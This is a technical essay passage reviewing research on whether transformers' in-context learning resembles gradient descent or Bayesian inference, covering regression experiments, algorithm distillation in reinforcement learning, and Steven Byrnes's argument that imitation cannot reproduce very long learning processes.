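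Bayesian inference combines the evidence in the examples with a prior, which is how likely each rule was before seeing them. In these networks, the prior comes from the mixture of synthetic tables. As with ridge regression above, a network that minimises its average error over many random tasks has to make the best prediction given both the examples and the frequency of each kind of task. For networks like TabPFN, this is the ideal result of training, and only tests can show how close a trained network comes to it.

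Good predictions on real data also depend on how well the synthetic tables represent real ones. Suppose 90% of the synthetic tables follow rule A and 10% follow rule B, and the labelled rows of a new table fit both rules equally well. If A puts the next row in category 1 and B puts it in category 0, an ideally trained network gives category 1 a probability of 90%. If most real tables follow rule B, the network will usually favour the wrong category until it has enough labelled rows to rule out A.

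## Is in-context learning really gradient descent?

In-context learning is gradient descent in one case, a single layer of linear attention trained on linear regression. The trained layer performs one step of gradient descent, and both its weights and its predictions match those of a layer constructed by hand to do so. For deeper networks, the evidence is mostly that their predictions are similar to those of gradient descent, and for language models the evidence is weaker still.

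### Why similar predictions prove little

Several learning methods give almost the same answer on ordinary data. Suppose y = wx plus noise, and a learner must estimate w from 100 identical examples. The table compares least squares, ridge regression with a penalty of 1, and ten gradient descent steps of size 0.5, starting from zero. A fourth method is limited to three possible weights, −1, 1 and 2, and averages them according to how well each fits the examples, assuming noise with a variance of 1.

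| Each example | Least squares | Ridge regression | Gradient descent | Average over −1, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| x = 0.1, y = 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| x = 1, y = 20 | 20.00 | 19.80 | 19.98 | 2.00 |

The first row can't show which method a network uses. With small inputs, all four methods give different answers, because ridge regression shrinks its estimate more when the data are weak, and ten gradient steps make little progress when the slope is shallow. Large outputs distinguish the last method from the others, because it can never estimate a weight above 2.

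Some of the candidate explanations are compatible. If the weights and the noise both follow bell curves, ridge regression with the right penalty gives exactly the Bayesian answer. *Transformers as Statisticians* constructs transformers that come close to this answer by approximating ridge regression. A network could be Bayesian and also use gradient descent, because "Bayesian" describes which answer a learner gives and gradient descent is one way of computing an answer.

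A transformer could also reach the answer without repeated steps. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes a trained linear-attention network that calculates the least-squares estimate directly from its formula. The network was trained to output that estimate, and a penalty on the weights probably encouraged a simple solution, so the result shows only that training can produce such a network.

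### Prompts unlike those in training

The training data affect which method a network resembles. Garg and colleagues trained their network on noise-free examples. When they added noise at test time, its error followed that of least squares, including the rise near 20 examples, where there are as many examples as weights. Ridge regression would have been the better method for noisy data. The networks that Akyürek and colleagues trained on noisy examples behaved like ridge regression.

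*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) changed the prompts more drastically. Each input had 20 numbers, but the training inputs all lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace. With two numbers per input, this would be like training only on points along one line and testing on the whole plane. Given enough examples, least squares works on any inputs, but the transformers failed on inputs outside the training subspace. Restricting the hidden weights instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Even on prompts like those in training, the transformers' error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

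These results rule out least squares as a full description of the networks. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent, because a network can perform gradient descent and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The one-layer network in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, for instance, provably learns a preconditioned gradient step but does badly when the distribution of the example inputs changes. Its preconditioning matrix is fixed to suit the training inputs, so if a prompt's inputs are three times as large, its estimate of the weights comes out nine times too large.

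The training inputs don't constrain what that matrix does in directions they never cover. And if the hidden weights always lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, a good learner should ignore the other directions, because it can then find the weights from 10 examples instead of 20. Some of the failures that Hill and colleagues found may therefore occur because the model's learning method fits its training data too closely, not because the model has no learning method.

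A more telling test is to multiply every output in the prompt by the same number. The predictions of least squares, ridge regression, Newton's method and gradient descent from zero all scale by that number too, even if gradient descent uses a learned matrix. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) tried this on 12-layer transformers trained on polynomials with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. As the outputs grew, the transformers' predictions fell increasingly short of this scaling.

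The errors grew quickly outside the training range. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in the training range, 0.62 with coefficients of up to 3, and 27 with coefficients of up to 10. Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 in the last case, while least squares stayed exact.

Part of the cause is the final normalisation step, which puts a fixed limit on the network's predictions. But a network trained without this step failed in much the same way. Naim and colleagues also found that attention narrowed to fewer tokens when the final input was far outside the training range. When that input came from a range nine times as wide, first-layer attention was spread over the equivalent of only about 1.8 tokens. Flattening the attention didn't solve the problem, and neither did longer training or a wider training range.

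So none of the standard methods describes these networks outside their training range. Within that range, a network might still approximate one of them, but only with limited precision. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' error levelled off at about 0.00001, nine orders of magnitude higher than gradient descent's. They traced some of the difficulty to multiplication, which transformers struggled to learn precisely.

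### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

The last column of the first table represents a network that has memorised its training tasks. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues studied when this happens by varying the number of distinct weight vectors in the training data. With few vectors, transformers behaved like a Bayesian learner that knows those vectors and works out which one a prompt uses, but with enough vectors, they behaved like ridge regression, which also works for new ones. The researchers called the second behaviour "non-Bayesian" because an ideal Bayesian learner would have considered only the vectors used in training.

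*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two behaviours in linear regression, a classification task and a task with urns of coloured balls. In the urn task, each sequence lists balls drawn from one urn, and the network predicts the next ball. Suppose the training data came from two urns, one with 50% red balls and one with 90%, and a new sequence has 70 red balls and 30 blue. A network that has memorised the urns gives red a probability of 50%, because the first urn is the better match for the sequence. A network that estimates the proportion of red balls from the sequence gives about 70%.

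Training on more tasks again favoured the general method. With an intermediate number of tasks, however, networks learned the general method first and then gradually replaced it with recall, so further training made them worse at new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. The general method is simpler, which favors it early in training, but recall fits the training data better, which matters more as training continues. They expressed this trade-off as a formula with three adjustable numbers, which predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without using the networks' weights. The networks also switched to recall later when there were more tasks, and the delay grew faster than the number of tasks.

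The formula describes what the networks predict, not how they compute it. A network using the general method might run gradient descent, Newton's method or something else, but one that picks from a stored list doesn't need to run any of them. The right description of a network may therefore change if it switches between these two approaches during training.

### Parities in the prompt

*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) labelled the examples in each prompt with a new random rule about bits instead of a linear function. Transformers had perfect accuracy on rules such as "bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0". Two kinds of network without attention did too, so this ability doesn't depend on attention.

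Transformers did much worse on hidden parities. In the easiest version, the label depended on only 2 of 10 bits, which leaves 45 possible rules. With 140 points per prompt, transformers got 53.7% of the final labels right, barely better than chance. A small feed-forward network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples got 100%. A transformer that ran gradient descent on such a network inside its forward pass would have solved the task, so these transformers had not learned to do that. When the label depended on 3 of 20 bits, the small network failed too, although Gaussian elimination could have found the rule from the examples.

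Transformers did solve hidden parities when each prompt began with a "teaching sequence", a few examples chosen so that only one rule fits them. They could therefore store a parity rule and apply it, but training didn't teach them to find the rule from random examples. The obstacles to learning parity by gradient descent may also hinder the training that is supposed to produce the in-context learner.

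### Do language models do it?

In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that GPT models secretly perform gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt. Their argument starts from the fact that training a linear layer by gradient descent adds Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ to its weights, where xᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is the error signal for it, scaled by the step size. For a new input x, this changes the layer's output by

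Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · x).

Linear attention returns Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q), which has the same form. Dai and colleagues therefore interpreted the values vᵢ as gradients and attention as an update to the model.

But any linear attention layer has this form, even one with random weights. For vᵢ to be a gradient, it would have to contain the model's error on example i, and the algebra doesn't show that it does. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this objection and criticises the experiments.

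Dai and colleagues compared the changes attention makes with those made by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. The two kinds of change resembled each other more than either resembled random changes. But according to the post, random changes usually make a model worse, while fine-tuning and examples in the prompt both make it better, so we should expect some similarity whatever the mechanism. The highest similarity between the two sets of attention patterns was 0.687, where 1 is a perfect match. Dai and colleagues also restricted fine-tuning to the key and value matrices, which made the comparison more favourable.

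In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested whether ordinary training on text produces weights that perform gradient descent in context, as the handmade ones do. They used text-classification tasks and LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023.

One test changed the order of the examples, which makes no difference to full-batch gradient descent. Shen and colleagues put eight examples in ten different orders and found that the model's output probabilities varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than when they fine-tuned the model on them, even with kinds of fine-tuning in which order matters. This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent but not a rough version of it, because, as Rezaee (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Replacement*, position encodings and one-way attention make language models sensitive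 to order anyway.

Another test compared the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. When both methods used the same examples, they had fewer of these tokens in common than two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On a task about news topics, fine-tuning gave 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512. Prompting reached comparable accuracy to the latter with only a few examples.

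Shen and colleagues also object that the handmade construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while LLaMA's have far fewer zeros. This objection is less persuasive, because rotating a network's internal coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing what it computes.

The tests are good evidence that prompting is not equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence on whether part of the model trains a much smaller model on the examples, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. The gap remained when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible part of the model.

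### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *Learning without training*. For any given query, the context has the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the weights of its feed-forward network.

Let a be the attention output for the query without the context, a + δ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. With the context, the network calculates W(a + δ). It would get the same result without the context if W changed by

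ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

because ΔW multiplied by a is Wδ. This matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Of all the changes that have the required effect on a, it is the smallest.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), with a = (2, 0) and δ = (1, 3). With the context, the result is W(a + δ) = W(3, 3) = (6, 3). Since Wδ = (4, 3) and ‖a‖² = 4, ΔW has the rows (2, 0) and (1.5, 0). W + ΔW then has the rows (3, 1) and (1.5, 1), and multiplying it by a also gives (6, 3).

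This calculation doesn't involve a label, an error or a task. The result holds for random weights, for prompts that contain no examples, and for recurrent networks. It would hold even if the context made the model's answer worse. The model never computes ΔW, and ΔW generally differs from query to query, whereas ordinary training produces a single set of weights that is used for all queries.

Dherin and colleagues also show that as the context grows token by token, the weight changes can be written as gradient descent. But they point out that any sequence of changes can be written this way. To get a change G from a step of size h, we can define the loss as −(G · W)/h, where G · W is the sum of the products of matching entries. Its gradient is −G/h, so one step of gradient descent adds exactly G. Because the loss is defined by the change it is supposed to explain, a low loss needn't mean good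 predictions.

To show that a network has learned a useful learning algorithm, we would need evidence that these changes improve its answers on new tasks, and that they do so because of training. Dherin and colleagues provide some such evidence. In a transformer trained on linear regression, adding examples to the prompt reduced the error much as fine-tuning on them did, and the two kinds of weight change pointed in similar directions. This supports the idea that the network learns from the examples. But the objection to Dai and colleagues' comparison applies here too, because two changes that both reduce the error may be similar without coming from the same algorithm.

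### Other explanations

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that language models perform implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, a model learns from its training text that documents have hidden themes or tasks, and it uses the examples in a prompt to infer which one applies. Given "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", it infers that the task is to name capitals, then completes "Germany:" using what it learned in training. Gradient descent on the two examples could not supply the word "Berlin", because neither example contains it.

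This helps explain why a few examples in a prompt can work as well as hundreds used for fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues accordingly distinguish recognising a known task from learning a new one. But the account leaves open how the model makes the inference, and Raventós and colleagues showed that a transformer can solve tasks that weren't in its training data.

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are a more concrete mechanism. They carry out the copying method described earlier, usually with attention heads in two layers. A head in the first layer records the previous token at each position. A head in a later layer finds a position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. With approximate matching, the same mechanism can find the most similar example in a prompt and copy its label. This is nearest-neighbour classification,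 a simple learning algorithm that involves no gradients. But this algorithm doesn't explain how a network fits a linear function precisely, which requires combining many examples.

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested whether language models can do more than recognise familiar tasks. They gave models including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 strings of bits labelled by random rules, chosen from so many that the exact tasks almost certainly never appeared in the training text. The models did about as well as nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest example. They must have learned something from the examples, but a method that simple could explain their accuracy.

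## Can a transformer imitate a learning process that runs for millions of steps?

Nobody has yet shown that a transformer with fixed weights can imitate a learning process that runs for millions of steps. The in-context learners in the previous two sections mostly worked from about a hundred examples or fewer. An agent that learns to play a video game, by contrast, may update its weights millions of times, and each update builds on earlier ones. Transformers can imitate shorter learning processes on simple tasks, but researchers disagree about whether the same approach could work for very long ones.

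### Algorithm distillation

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to earn more of them, normally by changing its weights. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to do this in context. Their method has three stages:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the teacher, learns many tasks from scratch. The researchers save its full history on each task, from its first clumsy attempts until it stops improving.
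2. A transformer, the student, trains on excerpts from these histories. At each step it has to predict the teacher's next action from the earlier observations, actions and rewards.
3. The researchers freeze the student's weights and give it a new task. Its own actions and their results fill its context window, and it chooses each action by predicting what the teacher would do next.

Each excerpt covers several episodes, or attempts at the task. The teacher gets better over time, so its next action is likely to be slightly better than the ones before. A student that predicts this action well should therefore improve a little on the behaviour in its context window, and should keep improving as its own better attempts fill that window. Apart from the unusual data, the training is standard. A small GPT-style transformer learns by gradient descent to predict the next action.

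| Task | What the agent has to find | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Which of ten levers tend to pay out | 100 pulls |
| Dark Room | An invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | 20 steps per episode |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door, on the same size of grid | 50 steps per episode |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D room, using only images | 50 steps per episode |

The student learned new tasks in all four settings. In the bandit task, the good levers were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test, yet the student did nearly as well as its teacher. On the two grid tasks, it matched RL², a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a network to adapt in context. Laskin and colleagues treat RL²'s performance as an approximate upper limit. On Watermaze, the student came within 13% of RL². A transformer trained the same way but only on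 expert play failed to learn in most of the tasks.

The context window had to hold two to four episodes for near-optimal results. Results also depended on the number of training tasks. Key-to-Door has 6,561 tasks, one for each combination of key and door positions. Students that trained on 18 or fewer showed no learning on new tasks, and the best students trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

The student also improved in fewer episodes than its teacher, although the teacher performed slightly better in the end. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, so the student learned to make ten episodes' worth of progress in one.

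### Learning or remembering?

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a much simpler rule could explain many of these results. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal, which stays the same across episodes. A student can therefore do well by wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to the same place in every later episode. This also explains why expert play was such poor training data. Experts always reach the goal, so their records don't show what to do when no reward appears.

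Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect student would do:

P(action | history) = Σ P(task | history) · P(teacher's action | history, task),

where the sum runs over all the training tasks. Suppose the history so far makes goal A 80% likely and goal B 20% likely. At this stage of its learning, the teacher would go left 90% of the time if the goal were A and 20% of the time if it were B. The student then goes left with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%.

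A perfect student identifies its task and then behaves as the teacher would. If the training tasks cover nearly all the possibilities, as they do in Dark Room, identifying the task may be most of what the student needs to learn. The formula applies only to histories that the teacher could have produced, so it doesn't determine what the student does on a run longer than any in its training.

### Later systems

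*Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that transformers trained to imitate entire learning histories often inherit the faults of the algorithms that produced them. To remedy this, it filters the histories before training. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) instead gives more weight to actions that seem better than average.

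*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) adds a search over action sequences. Its transformer also predicts the next observation and reward. Before each move, the system uses these predictions to test several action sequences, keeps and extends those with the highest predicted rewards, and then takes the first action of the best one. It needed far fewer interactions with the environment than earlier methods on versions of Dark Room and on simulated robot tasks. But the search is ordinary code, so the transformer didn't learn to plan this way from the algorithm it imitates.

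Other work tries to give the student a longer memory, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the context's length. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on four simulated robot tasks, slightly on two and more clearly on the other two.

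Ma and colleagues added a second transformer that compresses older experience into a few vectors. They tested it on a bandit task with an interruption, in which the agent pulls levers 50 times, goes through a series of meaningless steps, then pulls levers another 50 times. All the students trained on interruptions of 50 steps. When the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, the student with compressed memory still matched its teacher, while an ordinary student with a long context window did much worse. A student with a short window lost what it had learned before the interruption.

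How much context a student needs also depends on how far ahead it has to look. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the task of estimating future rewards, where a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. If the context is limited to m dimensions, below the number needed for an exact calculation, the smallest possible error is roughly proportional to

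γᵐ · max{1, 1/(m(1 − γ))}.

With m = 50, this is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9 but 1.2 for γ = 0.99.

Another system, OmniRL, was trained on a large range of randomly generated environments and then adapted to standard benchmark tasks it had never trained on. This adaptation is harder to explain by a rule about returning to the last reward. However, OmniRL did no better than agents trained specifically on each task.

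In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026), a frozen transformer imitated a version of Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, almost exactly and performed about the same. The transformer's average score was 0.488, compared with 0.486 for the version it imitated. A better-tuned version of Q-learning scored 0.532, close to the best possible score of 0.537.

### Byrnes's argument

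In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't teach a transformer to keep learning as people and reinforcement-learning agents do. He means building new knowledge on earlier new knowledge for a very long time, as a person does over a 20-year career, and not just keeping track of more information.

Suppose a transformer trains on the record of a deep Q-network, an agent that learns Atari games by adjusting its weights, as it improves over a million steps. Byrnes argues that the transformer won't go on to get much better than its teacher ever was in the record, for these reasons:

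- Imitation finds the closest match among the algorithms that the student can represent. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method described earlier, considers every program, so it would eventually find the teacher's own learning algorithm. A transformer will find only the forward pass that comes closest to the teacher's behaviour.
- After training, the student's weights are fixed. Its activations must therefore reproduce what the teacher did by changing its weights over millions of steps, many of which depended on earlier ones.
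- Writing notes doesn't help, because each forward pass reads them with the same weights and has to understand them from scratch.

He concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of steps of a large learning algorithm is to run them, actually updating the weights, and that this would no longer be imitation.

To support the claim about notes, Byrnes imagines a language model trained only on text that contains no linear algebra, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book or develop the subject further. A typical sentence in such a book explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of others. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader must first understand matrices and how to multiply them. A forward pass has only a fixed number of layers to work through all this before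 it produces a token, and the next pass has to start again. A person who spent months on the same book would find it easier and easier to read, because her brain would have changed.

Byrnes's argument is about long learning processes. He accepts that a transformer could imitate a few updates to a network's weights, or roughly what a person could learn in a minute. He doesn't conclude that language models can't become superintelligent. The argument also doesn't cover a model whose weights keep changing, for instance because it trains on its own outputs.

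### Does the argument hold?

Byrnes is right about a single forward pass, because its layers can carry out only a limited number of learning steps. But a transformer can get past that limit by writing out tokens, as the MicroPy interpreter did, and as the simple transformer did when it learned to write out many steps of gradient descent.

Byrnes replies that a language model could emulate any computer in this way without understanding what the computer was doing, and that no realistic system would learn a new science like that. He considers a model's notes to be just extra pages of the textbook, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass, the notes can't either.

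His critics think such notes might be possible, because reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, produce several versions, and look for a better one when it fails to understand. This moves the dispute from what a transformer can represent to what training can find and how efficiently the result would run, which neither side has measured.

A related reply is that the activations a language model stores as it generates text could play much the same part as updated weights. These include the keys and values of earlier tokens, which every later forward pass can use. They could, for instance, hold a representation of a newly explained concept.

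The main difficulty is that information in this store can't move from later layers to earlier ones. When processing token 72, for example, layer 4 can't use what layer 7 computed about token 12. It can use only what the layers before it computed, so results from later layers can reach it only through written tokens. One supporter of this reply concedes that current models are bad at building such representations, and that ordinary training on text may not teach them to.

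Others object that Byrnes blames imitation for a limit of the architecture. A transformer trained by reinforcement learning would have the same fixed number of layers. Conversely, a recurrent network with a large enough memory could in principle store all of the teacher's weights and update them at every step, even if it learned to do so by imitation. Byrnes agrees that this is possible but doubts that training would find such a network or that it would run with a reasonable amount of compute. The results with Mamba and compressed memory suggest that memory design matters, but the tasks tested were far too small to settle the question.

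The most promising reply is that the student might learn an update rule from short runs and then repeat it, instead of learning millions of different steps. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually apply the same rule over and over. In an informal experiment, one reader of Byrnes's argument trained a recurrent network to imitate a bandit algorithm for 50 steps, and the network continued to learn until step 100.

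Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, provide stronger evidence. They trained one layer of linear attention to perform a single update of SARSA, an algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action. It corrects its estimates by the error

r + γ · (value of the next action) − (value of this action),

where r is the reward just received. Suppose the agent values an action at 2, receives a reward of 1 and values its next action at 3. With γ = 0.5, the error is 1 + 0.5 × 3 − 2 = 0.5, so the first estimate was too low.

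The network trained on 5,000 small, randomly generated problems, and its weights came to match a handmade construction. Liang and Lai then froze the weights and applied the network repeatedly to 100 new problems. Its performance stayed close to that of real SARSA even over long runs. It also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike those in training.

Here, a transformer learned an update rule and applied it repeatedly. But the training supplied the correct result of every update, ordinary code put the new values back into the input each time, and there were only 36 values to update. In algorithm distillation, the student sees only the teacher's observations, actions and rewards, so it would have to infer both the rule and the hidden values that the rule changes. Byrnes doubts that this is practical for large learners, because the search for the right algorithm would take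 too much computation. He notes that even ambitious searches for learning algorithms have covered only spaces where about 100 bits are enough to specify each candidate.

### The cut-off test

Byrnes also thinks research on algorithm distillation fails to separate learning what the teacher knew from learning how the teacher learned. He compares a student to someone who watches a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, then copies the friend's strategy and wins in two attempts. The viewer has learned how to beat that opponent but not how to work out a strategy for a new one. Similarly, a student that improves faster than its teacher hasn't necessarily learned how to learn.

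Byrnes proposes a test that could tell the two apart. Researchers would cut off the training histories well before the teacher reached its best performance, then let the student practise in the same environment for much longer. The teacher would have kept improving under its own algorithm. If the student also improves, using strategies that never appear in the histories, it has learned something about how to learn. If its performance levels off near where the histories end, it has probably learned only the skills the teacher had by then.

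Nobody seems to have published exactly this test. Laskin and colleagues let their teachers finish learning. A graph in a 2023 paper by Kirsch and colleagues shows the student's score rising above its teacher's. One of Byrnes's critics initially thought this passed the test, but the graph covers only the teacher's first 31 episodes, and the student had probably trained on later, better ones.

The closest experiment is in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023), which replaced the learning histories with artificial ones. On the grid tasks, these came from a program that had the goal's location but was made to act randomly, at first all the time and then less and less often. Its scores rose gradually, as they would during learning, but the program never learned anything. Students trained on these records still improved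 in context on new tasks, so this kind of improvement doesn't require a real learning algorithm for the student to copy.

In some experiments, Zisman and colleagues never let the randomness fall to zero. Even the best behaviour in the training data then reached only 40% of the best possible score in Dark Room and 50% in the other two tasks. The students did much better:

| Task | Average score of the best policy in the data | Student's score |
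|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

This looks like a pass, but the students may only have filtered out the noise. Suppose the program takes the right step 60% of the time and otherwise moves at random. A student that usually picks the program's most common action will do better than the program without learning anything new.

The results with more noise support this explanation. When Zisman and colleagues capped the program's score in Key-to-Door at 30% of the maximum, the program rarely reached the door, and the student had trouble learning to find the door. With a 15% cap, the student learned only to collect the key. An agent that was really learning from rewards could have kept exploring until it found the door.

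The speed of improvement also mattered. Students did best when the randomness faded over 2,000 episodes and worse when it faded over 4,000 or 10,000, probably because the context window then covered too little progress. This would be a serious problem for a history of millions of steps, unless researchers skipped most of the steps, as Laskin and colleagues did on a smaller scale.

A proper cut-off test would therefore need a task in which further progress requires a new strategy, not just fewer mistakes. A failure would also need careful interpretation, because the student would be working with longer histories than any in its training, and earlier sections described many transformers that fail on longer inputs even when they have learned a suitable step.

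### Concepts missing from the training data

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment either, which would require removing the subject, and everything that depends on it, from a huge body of text and then training a large model from scratch. Byrnes's evidence is indirect. For example, he points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data and that models tend to struggle with large, unusual private codebases. Both fit his view, but they would also make sense if models could learn new concepts from context, though slowly or unreliably. At least one critic agrees that the models of early 2026 would fail the experiment but thinks larger ones might pass.

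Existing tests remove much less knowledge. In the study that made a small model unlearn Dijkstra's algorithm, the model could still use everything else it knew about graphs and shortest paths. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave language models new, random labelling rules, but each was a simple rule about bits. Neither test requires a model to learn one unfamiliar concept and then use it to understand the next, which Byrnes thinks a model with fixed weights cannot do.
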